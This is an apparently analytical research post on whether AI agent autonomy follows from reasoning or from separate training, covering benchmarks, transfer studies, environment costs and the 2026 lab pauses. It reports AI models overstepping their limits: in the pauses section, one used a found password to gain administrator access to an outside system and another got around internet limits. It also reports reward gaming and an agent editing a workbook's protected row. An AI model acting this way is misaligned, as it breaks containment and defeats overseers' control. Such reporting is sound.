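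Companies' priorities may explain why computer use stayed about two years behind while growing equally fast. By Amodei's account, reinforcement learning was applied to mathematics and code first, so computer use would have started late. Differences between companies also fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% on OSWorld, well below the Claude model released three months earlier, and then OpenAI's score rose to 75.0% with GPT-5.4. A jump that large looks more like the result of targeted work than of better reasoning, although Digitalic doesn't report how OpenAI achieved it.

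But the low-priority explanation is not really an alternative to the view that computer use needs its own training. If better reasoning alone produced computer use, it wouldn't matter how much priority laboratories gave it.

Running one model at different levels of reasoning effort is the closest thing to a direct test, because the model's training stays the same. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 completed 19% to 22% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks at low effort and 31% to 44% at maximum effort. More reasoning can therefore help a lot when a model can already use a computer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, completed 9.3% of tasks at medium effort and 8.3% at maximum, though its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%. Neither comparison shows how a model with strong reasoning but no training in computer use would perform.

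### Using code instead of the mouse

Epoch AI found that an agent can do about 15% of OSWorld tasks using only typed commands in a terminal. For another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, it can fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet by editing the file with a program, barely using the spreadsheet software. This passes because OSWorld's graders check only the final result.

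A higher OSWorld score may therefore mean that a model has become better at programming rather than at using a screen. Better programming can't explain all of the progress, because even if Claude Opus 4.8 had solved every task in that 45%, it would still have needed to solve about 70% of the rest to reach 83.4%. But the score is still a poor measure of any ability specific to computer use, and models could be further behind on tasks that need the mouse than it suggests.

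It also makes the low scores of 2024 more surprising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already good at fixing software, so it should have been able to complete many of these tasks by writing code, yet it scored 14.9% from screenshots and 22.0% in the extended version. Either the harness made it hard to use code, or the model didn't apply its programming skill to desktop tasks. The second possibility would resemble what happened when Amazon put mathematics problems inside web pages.

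OSWorld 2.0 has more tasks that depend on the visible interface, but agents still often avoid using that interface. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these methods and the screen. Writing code is often faster than clicking, but it can cause errors that clicking would not. When asked to add approved purchases to a workbook, GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one approval.

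## Whether training in one environment carries over to others

Comparisons between finished models can't isolate the effect of practice at acting, but researchers can isolate it by training one model in some environments and testing it in new ones. The two views lead to different predictions about the results.

If autonomy follows from general reasoning, a model needs practice only to learn the mechanics of acting, such as how to call a tool and when to stop. Learning these in one environment should improve its performance in almost all others, and training on mathematics should also make it a better agent. If autonomy is a collection of separate skills, practice should help mostly in the environment where it took place and in similar ones, and mathematics should help little. Amodei expects more transfer as models train in a wider range of environments.

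A rough measure of transfer is the average gain on tests outside the training environment divided by the gain inside it. An agent that improves by 40 points in the shop where it trained and by an average of 4 points elsewhere has a ratio of 10%. The same gain may be much harder to achieve on one test than on another, so only large differences in this ratio are informative.

### Practice in 1,978 environments

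In *Agent-World* (2026), researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in 1,978 environments built by AI agents. Each environment has a database gathered from the web and a set of tools for reading or changing it. The models first imitated 40,000 recorded attempts by a ByteDance model, then trained with GRPO on 5,000 tasks. The smaller model's scores changed as follows:

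| Test | Qwen3-8B | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information with a search tool | 7.0% | 47.0% |
| Customer service for a retailer | 34.0% | 72.8% |
| Customer service for a telecoms company | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| Customer service for an airline | 26.5% | 40.0% |
| Working with a Postgres database | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Operating a web browser | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Making single tool requests | 90.2% | 83.3% |

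The gains were largest in search and customer service, while browser use did not improve. The paper gives an average of 61.8% for customer service, but that figure matches the average for the retailer and the telecoms company alone. The average is 54.6% when all three are included, as they are in the paper's 26.2% for the untrained model.

The researchers report that the trained model did no worse on core mathematics tests and improved on most of their seven reasoning tests. It also got better at repairing software, but that improvement isn't guaranteed. EnvScaler-8B, which other researchers had trained in synthesized environments, did worse on SWE-bench Verified than Qwen3-8B without that training.

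The researchers also varied the number of training environments. The model averaged 18.4% on four of the tests with no environments and 38.5% with all of them. The score rose most between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that. This fits Amodei's prediction quite well, but his prediction was about spreading the same amount of practice over more environments. If the model also practiced more when it had more environments, some of the gain came from the extra practice.

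The experiment may make transfer look easier than it is. The 40,000 imitated attempts came from another company model, so some of the gain may come from copying that model's skill rather than from practice. The tests also resemble the training. Many of the training environments copy services that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, and the database and browser tests use the same kind of service.

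### Practice in a single environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found much less transfer from narrower training. Using the training software AgentGym-RL, they trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in one of five text environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were online shopping, answering questions with a search engine, household tasks, a crafting game and a grid world.

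The 3B model gained an average of 50.7 points in the environment where it was trained and 3.3 in the others. The 7B model gained 41.5 and 3.4 points respectively. The transfer ratios are therefore about 7% and 8%, close to what the bundle view predicts.

After the 7B model practised only easy shopping tasks, its success rate on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%, so the models' poor transfer to other environments wasn't due to memorising particular tasks. The 7B model had learned how that shop worked, which helped little with kitchen tasks.

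Skills carried over between similar environments. Training on answering questions with a search engine raised the 7B model's shopping score by 18.5 points, because the model learned to search for the important details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box. Training in one environment could also hurt performance in another. The grid world lists the valid actions at every turn, and a model trained there came to depend on the list, so its shopping score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%.

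Xi and colleagues describe one case in which error recovery transferred poorly. After a failed search query, a model trained on search made its next query more specific, while a model trained on household tasks kept repeating almost the same query and failed. If recovery came with general reasoning, the second model should have recovered too, though one case with a small model is weak evidence.

Training at Meta had worse results. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments: shopping, household tasks, a simulated science laboratory or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Because the model could barely do some of the tasks, they first gave it examples from every environment except Sokoban. Training in any one environment then lowered its score in each of the other three. The average loss was 4.4 points, while the average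 gain in the trained environment was 36 points. Some of what the model lost was knowledge it had just gained from the examples, which may be easier to lose than older knowledge.

Surface similarity between environments mattered less than one might expect. The household and laboratory environments involve similar actions, but agents trained on Sokoban succeeded on 13% of laboratory tasks, compared with 10% for agents trained on household tasks. Liu and colleagues think that training harms performance in other environments less when the training environment has more information to sift through and requires longer plans. They tested part of this idea by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw, without changing the task. This generally improved scores in the other environments.

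Reasoning made a much larger difference. When the model wrote out its thoughts during household training, it later succeeded at 30.5% of shopping tasks. When it acted without writing them out, it succeeded at only 1.0%, even though it still gained 51 points on household tasks. A model can apparently learn one environment by forming habits that are useless elsewhere unless it adapts them by reasoning. This supports part of the reasoning view, because reasoning protects what the model can already do. But it doesn't show that reasoning can replace practice, since even the model that reasoned had scored higher at shopping before it practised household tasks. There were also exceptions, such as Sokoban, where the model did better after shopping practice if it had trained without thinking.

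### From office work to repairing software

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion at a time. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training environment. The environment's 363 tasks cover 27 kinds of office work, including spreadsheets, calendars and web browsing, but no software engineering. A successful attempt usually takes 30 to 40 turns.

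| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the training environment | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (office and other tool use) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL V4 (tool requests) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

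Scores on the five outside tests rose by 5.4 points on average, so the transfer ratio is about 31%, roughly four times the ratio Xi and colleagues found. The Toolathlon result is the least surprising, because the training environment reused some of Toolathlon's tools. SWE-Bench Pro is the best test of transfer, because the model wasn't trained on anything like it.

The researchers compared how the model worked on 731 software tasks before and after training. After training, it ran a formal test in 73% of attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. In one task, an old test checked for behaviour that the instructions told the agent to change. The untrained model restored the old behaviour to make the test pass, while the trained model recognised that the test was out of date. An agent working on a spreadsheet has to do something similar when it fixes a problem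 without breaking a rule it was given earlier.

Checking one's work and keeping to the original goal therefore look like general habits that office tasks can teach. But the model may have copied these habits from Kimi K2.6. Before its reinforcement learning, it imitated 3,000 of Kimi K2.6's successful attempts at the same office tasks, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two stages. If imitation alone taught the habits, they still transferred from office tasks to software repair, but the experiment wouldn't show that a model can discover such habits through its own practice. The result also comes from a single training run.

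*KLong* (2026), which trains an agent for extremely long tasks, reports smaller gains outside that training. The agent's score rose from 60.8% to 62.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.58% to 16.67% on a hard version of Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench scores match 7 and then 8 successes in 48 attempts.

### How training on long tasks breaks down

Mehta and colleagues ran into several problems with practice on long tasks. The untrained model completed only 16.8% of the tasks even once in four attempts. With pass-or-fail grading, it would have learned almost nothing from the rest, because every attempt would have earned the same score. The researchers instead gave partial credit for each requirement the agent met. They also gave agents with low scores up to 0.40 for effort, such as making several tool calls and finishing normally. With these changes, 82.7% of the tasks produced some reward.

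An earlier version rewarded the model partway through an attempt. The model learned to earn those rewards without completing the job, so the researchers went back to one reward at the end. The model also sometimes repeated a malformed tool call until it ran out of context, so they condensed the record of corrected mistakes and kept only the model's most recent reasoning. Very large tool outputs, such as whole spreadsheets, also filled the context, so the researchers moved them into files the agent could search.

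Training on the same 363 tasks again did not help either. In the second pass, the model's choices became less varied and its rewards fell, and after the third its performance was worse still. The researchers suspect that the model had begun to overfit and that more varied tasks would help more than repetition. If so, a developer can't make up for a narrow set of environments by training in them for longer.

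### New abilities or greater reliability

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared what an agent could solve in many attempts before and after training, to see whether it had gained new abilities or only become more reliable. If an agent succeeds in *c* out of *n* recorded attempts, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

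1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 8 is about 24%. The researchers also limited how many times the agent could search, because no number of attempts will help if answering takes two searches and the agent is allowed only one.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 200 questions that required searching. They then counted how many of 100 new problems of each kind the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts:

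| Kind of problem | Before | After | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the last kind, the trained and untrained models scored about the same when each had a single attempt, and the trained model pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew. If training had only made the model more reliable, the gap would have been large at first and closed as the untrained model got more attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training taught the agent something new.

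The numbers are too small for much confidence. The mathematics results show that three problems can be gained and three lost by chance. If training made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about a fifth of the time. Combining both kinds of search gives ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Some "newly solved" problems may also have been solvable before training, since a problem that the untrained model solves in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

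Their analysis of the cause also suggests that what the model learned was only modestly new. Training made it rely more on strategies it already had, and most of the improvement came from how it combined the information it found rather than from what it searched for. The skill that improved most was therefore close to reasoning, although the model got no better at mathematics.

*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) found that, in mathematics with tools, training mostly improved reliability. With 16 answers sampled for each problem, training mainly increased the number of problems on which nearly all 16 were correct.

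On long tasks, the distinction between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable is partly lost. Suppose a job has 30 stages and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each one. It will finish the job about once in 800 attempts, so 64 attempts would probably show no success. If training raises the chance to 98% per stage, the agent will finish more than half the time. Judged by the number of finished jobs, it would seem to have gained a new ability, even though it could already do every stage. Training that only improves reliability can therefore enable an agent to complete long tasks autonomously when it almost never could before.

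### From mathematics to acting, and back

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another to imitate a larger model's written reasoning.

| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
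| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (questions about planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Training on mathematics clearly improved the model's answers to other written questions when the training used reinforcement learning. The planning score rose most, but the base model's score of 10.7% is so low that it may often have failed to format its answers correctly. More importantly, none of these tests requires the model to act, and reasoning tests already cover the part of an agent's work that involves answering questions about a plan.

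An environment builder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well. Environment builders have a commercial reason to say so, but experiments that test how models act mostly support the claim. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026), training on mathematics produced most of the gain on ordinary reasoning tests. But the best results on ALFWorld and WebShop, which test acting, came from adding games to the mathematics and grading the model's steps.

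*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) comes closer to a decisive experiment. It describes a model first trained for difficult reasoning without any data on tool use. After the same introductory training as agents, this model did substantially worse than a Qwen base model on most agentic tests. Qwen might have been better for other reasons, but the gap narrowed substantially when tool-use data was added to the first model's pretraining. In later reinforcement learning, the version that had seen this data also trained more stably and reached a higher level than the version that had not.

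This is a problem for the claim that a good reasoner needs only a little practice, because the reasoning model had a little practice and still fell behind. Defenders of the claim could reasonably reply that the model's reasoning wasn't good enough yet, or that more reinforcement learning would have closed the gap. But in giving either reply, they would concede that practice still mattered a lot for this model.

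Training a model to act seems to leave its mathematical ability roughly unchanged. Zhai and colleagues' model solved 84 mathematics problems both before and after it learned to search. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on household tasks. Reinforcement learning roughly preserved its mathematics and science scores, while imitation alone lowered its science score by 6.9 points. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports the same contrast for a 3-billion-parameter model learning to use tools. If reasoning and acting relied on a single ability, as in Burnham's "deep" world, practice at acting should have raised mathematics scores. The main exception is Agent-World, whose model improved at reasoning but had also imitated another company model.

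### Small models and familiar tests

Most open experiments still use small models. In November 2026, *CrossEnv* (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to work across environments. Training might carry over more in larger models, because they start with more knowledge of the programs they encounter, but the evidence for this is weak. It carried over hardly more in Xi and colleagues' 7B model than in their 3B model. It carried over much more in Surge AI's 122B model, but that model had also been trained on 27 kinds of work and to imitate a strong agent, so its size may not be the reason.

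Held-out tasks can also come from the same environment as the training tasks, so improvement on them may be weak evidence that training carries over to other environments. In *Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026), the large model GLM 4.6 improved from 25.4% to 36.8% on tasks it had not seen, but those tasks came from the simulated customer-support environment it was trained in. Xi and colleagues' models improved by 40 or 50 points on such tasks and by about 3 in other environments.

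OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could measure transfer in their best models by leaving an environment out of a training run and testing on it afterwards, but they have not published such results. Among the open results, the benefit of varied training seems the most likely to extend to frontier models, because it appears in models from 8 to 122 billion parameters and the laboratories train in many kinds of environment. Reinforcement learning will probably also continue to preserve a model's mathematical ability. The harm from training in a single environment is less relevant, since no large laboratory trains a general model that way, and Xi and colleagues' models kept nearly all of their earlier skill when training moved to another environment.

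AliceAI's result is harder to extend to frontier models, because stronger reasoners may need less practice and frontier models have seen so much tool use that nobody can easily test how they would do without any. Outsiders could still test these models on programs released after their training ended, which no training environment could have copied. If each new model improved as much on those programs as on familiar ones, that would count against the bundle view. If models remained much worse on the new programs, laboratories would have to keep building environments for each new kind of work.

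## Whether training for autonomy can be funded or withheld separately

Improving assistants without making AI systems more autonomous depends on claim (3) being true in practice. Laboratories would have to spend identifiable money on training for autonomy, and that training would have to help agents working alone more than people using assistants. Models without the training would also have to stay dependent on people as their reasoning improved. There is good evidence about the spending, some about who benefits, and almost none about whether models without the training would stay dependent.

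### What laboratories pay for environments

The trade in RL environments is large and fairly easy to identify. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack. Most individual tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though a very complex software task occasionally costs $20,000.

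More than 35 companies had started selling environments by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. Even 500 copies at $20,000 each would cost only $10 million. The Information reports that annualized revenue at Fleet, one of the sellers, has grown from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million. Fleet annualizes by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it sold about $15 million of environments in that quarter.

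These sums leave out the environments that laboratories build themselves. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house, which saves them the vendors' margins and keeps their priorities secret. Software tasks can also be very cheap, because programs can produce them. SWE-rebench, a public collection, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub, and a language model wrote the installation instructions for each task. A task was kept only if some tests failed before the change, all of those passed after it, and nothing else broke, which left 21,336 tasks. The sales of environment companies don't include tasks like these.

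### The cost of practising in them

Laboratories appear to spend much less on buying environments than on computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, and Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI in 2026.

Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public, provides newer figures. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate, which is $6.8 billion with $2.7 billion for serving customers included. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If Anthropic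 did spend $1 billion a year on environments, half a year's purchases would equal about 8% of that $5.93 billion.

But this comparison understates the cost of agentic training because it leaves out the compute a model uses to practise in an environment, which takes many attempts at each task. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in compute per task from Mechanize, a startup that builds software engineering environments. A task bought for $1,000 would therefore cost $3,400 in total, and the laboratory would spend most of that on compute rather than pay it to the seller.

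If a laboratory spent $1 billion entirely on tasks, Mechanize's estimate would imply the following:

| Price per task | Tasks bought | Compute for practice |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $2.4 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |

The first row is implausible for Anthropic, since $12 billion is about what it would spend in a year on all training, research and internal use at its early 2026 rate. The other two rows are between a tenth and a fifth of that. Agentic training could therefore be a substantial part of Anthropic's computing bill, but this is a very rough estimate. Nobody has confirmed that Anthropic spent the $1 billion, and some of any such budget would go on website copies. Mechanize also has an interest in high estimates of compute, because they make expensive, well-made tasks look like better value. Laboratories also reuse environments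 for later models, which takes more compute but no new purchases.

Anthropic's accounts don't show whether training for autonomy can be funded or withheld separately. According to Tom's Hardware, the company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how that compute is divided. Its long-term contracts don't show this either, because Anthropic can decide much later how much of the computing power it has ordered will train agents. The amended prospectus lists $895 billion of commitments through 2045, nearly half of them due by the end of 2030, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

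Environments have their own market, but outsiders can't see a separate budget for autonomy. A laboratory could probably work out its own. Since August, OpenAI has applied special monitoring to all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it must be able to tell those training runs from others. But training with tools is not the same as training for autonomy, since a model that learns to run Python code may use it to check a sum for someone who is reading every line of its answer.

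### Whether the money also improves assistants

Most demand for training environments is for coding and office work, which are also among the tasks people most want help with. Much of Anthropic's revenue growth comes from businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. We can't tell from this how many customers check every change and how many leave Claude to work alone, but Anthropic can sell the same model to both.

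Kourabi and Patel describe how training for one product improves others. OpenAI keeps the logs of agents' attempts in its environments and uses them in *mid-training*, a stage between the first training on text and the final reinforcement learning. They write that this improves performance in all areas, which would include ordinary conversations in ChatGPT. But they don't report measurements, so agents could still benefit much more than other products.

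The two benefits are hard to tell apart in OpenAI's GDPval test. A model receives a request and some documents and produces professional work, such as a tax return or a set of slides, without help. An expert then compares the result with a human professional's. Experts rated GPT-5.2's work as good or better 71% of the time. The test can be seen as measuring autonomy, since the model works alone on tasks that, in many cases, take a person several hours. Kourabi and Patel see augmentation rather than automation in OpenAI's results, because the models let experts finish tasks faster and more cheaply. For example, a consultant who receives a good draft after ten minutes has a better assistant, even though the model wrote the draft alone.

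After its office training, Surge AI's model showed habits such as testing its code more often. These habits likewise make an agent more reliable when it works alone and make its work easier for a programmer to review.

These shared benefits don't refute claim (3). Sheep provide both wool and meat, but some breeds yield much more wool per kilogram of meat. Similarly, some kinds of training may improve assistance a lot while adding relatively little to autonomy. A funder could favour those kinds even if every kind of training that improved assistance also improved autonomy.

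Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned two growing kinds of task that might differ in this way: long jobs that an agent does from beginning to end, and tasks in which it exchanges several messages with a user. In the online shop, a long task would reward the agent for fixing the discount bug without help. A conversational version might reward it for asking the programmer which way discounts should round, proposing a change, and explaining it. Both would teach the agent to find the right file and read a failed test, but only the conversational version would teach it to involve the programmer.

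It is unclear how much this would achieve. Asking questions at the right moment also helps autonomous agents, and agents on OSWorld 2.0 failed partly because they guessed when they should have asked. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model for the same cost, one on each kind of task, then measure how many jobs each copy completes alone and how much time it saves people who work with it. The training experiments at Surge AI, Meta and Renmin University measured what agents could do, but not whether real people worked better with them.

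### Agentic training by other companies

A laboratory that withholds agentic training from its model can't be sure that the model will never receive it. Cursor and Windsurf, two companies that make programming tools, have trained competitive models without a large laboratory's resources, according to Kourabi and Patel. The companies can do this because they can see from their users' activity which tasks matter and which answers people accept.

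These companies do *post-training*, which starts from an existing model. A company that uses someone else's published base model can therefore skip the most expensive stage and pay only for the practice. Post-training can also change a model enormously. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. OpenAI spent far more on this than Cursor could, and much of it went on reasoning, but the example shows that a base model's initial abilities do little to limit what others can add later.

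An outside company could clearly afford many small rounds of agentic training. The 363 tasks in Surge AI's office training would cost about $730,000 at $2,000 each, and compute would add about $870,000 by Mechanize's figure. These estimates leave out staff costs, and the resulting agent still failed most new tasks in its own training environment.

Companies that sell environments make this training even harder to withhold. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so several laboratories can often buy the same environment. If one laboratory declines to buy, the seller still has other customers. Kourabi and Patel believe, without offering proof, that Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and that access to environments greatly helped improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. K2 Thinking also did badly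 on unfamiliar tools, so if Moonshot did buy environments, they didn't make its model good at everything an agent has to do.

Whether a developer can withhold training for autonomy depends largely on whether it publishes the model's weights. If DeepSeek released a strong reasoner with no training in tool use, anyone with enough computers could add that training. OpenAI or Anthropic could withhold it from a model whose weights they keep private, and outsiders could then improve only the harness. This policy would also depend on keeping the weights secure, because a thief could train the stolen model to act autonomously.

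### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some agentic training in 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' computer systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, four Anthropic models had reached real systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password, and used it to gain administrator access to an outside system. The companies wanted to contain their models rather than make them less autonomous, but the pauses still partly test whether a laboratory can stop this training while its other work continues.

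| Pause | What stopped | What continued or came next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments and some cybersecurity tests | New Claude models came out in September |
| OpenAI, September | Work with tools on the most capable models | Training resumed on October 1, without internet access |
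| Anthropic, November | The start of pre-training for the next frontier model | Other research and development continued; pre-training is due to start in January |

During its two-week training pause in August, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and attacked them itself to find weaknesses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It had already stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way of running code and reviewed workloads one at a time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called model progress "extremely rapid" when he announced the pause, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). OpenAI restarted the largest run on August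 28, according to its *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release, but it also uses reinforcement learning to train them to reason, so the pause did not cleanly separate autonomy from reasoning. To test claim (3), OpenAI would have had to stop practice in environments while continuing to train the models on mathematics and science questions.

Anthropic was more selective. In its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it described pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, which implies that it could leave others running. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and claimed, according to Tom's Hardware, that the model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. The pause didn't stop Anthropic from releasing a better product, but much of that model's training may have finished before the pause began.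 Anthropic also chose which environments to pause by risk, and an environment that teaches an agent to attack computers may add little to its ability to do routine work such as filing expenses.

OpenAI's second pause came closest to targeting agents. It followed an incident on September 20 in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models wherever they used tools. Under this rule, a model could in principle have continued to practise mathematics without tools. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

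None of these pauses lasted long enough to show whether autonomy stalls. By METR's fastest estimate, time horizons double every 89 days. If a model's progress stopped for two weeks, the trend would get only about 12% ahead of it (2^(14/89) ≈ 1.12). METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect that gap. The top of its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than four times the bottom, and progress would have to stop for about six months to produce a gap that large.

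The share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone also rose between March and October, a period that included the August pause and most or all of the September one. However, two measurements seven months apart can't show whether progress slowed for a few weeks in between.

### What has happened since October

When OpenAI restarted training, it kept one restriction, saying in an October 23 post that it would train frontier models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Agents that OpenAI had assigned to look for ways out of its research environments found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside.

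We could learn more from this restriction than from the short pauses if it lasts. OpenAI's models can still practise in code repositories and on copies of websites, but not on live ones. If their successors keep getting better at using the live web, then copies are enough to train that skill. If they improve at other work but lag on live websites, then withholding practice on those sites will have held back their autonomy there. OpenAI has not published a comparison that would settle the question. In the meantime, the restriction gives it another reason to buy or build copies.

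Anthropic, by contrast, has delayed the training that gives a model its general abilities. Amodei announced in a November 30 essay that pre-training of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he wanted more time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pre-training, not to all of the company's research and development.

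Someone worried about autonomy would rather delay training in environments than the next base model. Anthropic can continue to train its existing models in environments while the next base model is delayed, though it has fewer people to do so. If OpenAI really gained 18 months of progress from one base model, as Kourabi and Patel report, six weeks without a new one need not slow progress on agents much.

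OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a laboratory can stop environment training, or pre-training, while continuing much of its other work. Neither has trained a model on reasoning alone for a whole generation. The closest examples are older or smaller models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning model that AliceAI's developers trained without tool-use data, and both were weak agents. Those results suggest that withholding practice at agentic tasks can limit autonomy for a while, but they don't show how long the limit would last as reasoning improved.

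### Funding assistance instead of autonomy

A fund for assistive AI would be small compared with the laboratories' own budgets. A grant programme of $100 million would equal about half a percent of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. It could pay for better assistants, but laboratories would still fund the training of autonomous agents from their own revenue.

They also have strong reasons to do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Any laboratory with such a plan wants agents that can do research alone for long periods. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down without the rest of the industry. Amodei's announcement in November counts somewhat against this conclusion,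 since Anthropic delayed its own model without waiting for an agreement.

Anthropic warned investors that pauses could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors. Yet its shares rose on news of a six-week delay to its next model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may tolerate such a delay much better than a permanent decision not to sell agents.

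What a funder or a government should do about this depends on which view of autonomy is right.

If autonomy follows from general reasoning, paying for better reasoning in assistants also pays for autonomous agents. Withholding environments would at most delay them. Money for assistance would then do more good if it went into the way people use the models, such as tools for checking an agent's work and rules about which actions need approval. Website owners can impose limits as well. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, and such a block doesn't become any weaker when the agent gets better at mathematics. (A very capable agent might disguise itself as a person, so Amazon would still need ways to detect it.)

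If Amodei is right, a laboratory that gave up its training environments would sell worse assistants and lose customers to laboratories that kept theirs. Using only "assistive" environments would do little to prevent autonomy, since a model would generalize from those to working alone. A government could still decide to accept slower progress, but it would be slowing AI in general.

Proposals to fund assistance but not autonomy are most workable if autonomy is a set of separate skills. A funder could then pay for conversational tasks but not long, unattended ones, and laboratories could agree to leave out particular training environments, as Anthropic did in August. Such an agreement would have to cover companies like Cursor and the sellers of environments, as well as the large laboratories. Inspectors would need records of what the computers were doing, because a laboratory that builds its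 own tasks has no purchases to inspect. OpenAI's monitoring of training with tools suggests that at least one laboratory could supply such records.

If Dwarkesh Patel is right that agents mainly lack on-the-job learning, the choice is simpler, because funders could decline to support research on updating a model's weights after release. But that would also deprive users of something they want, an assistant that remembers how they work and stops repeating mistakes they have corrected.
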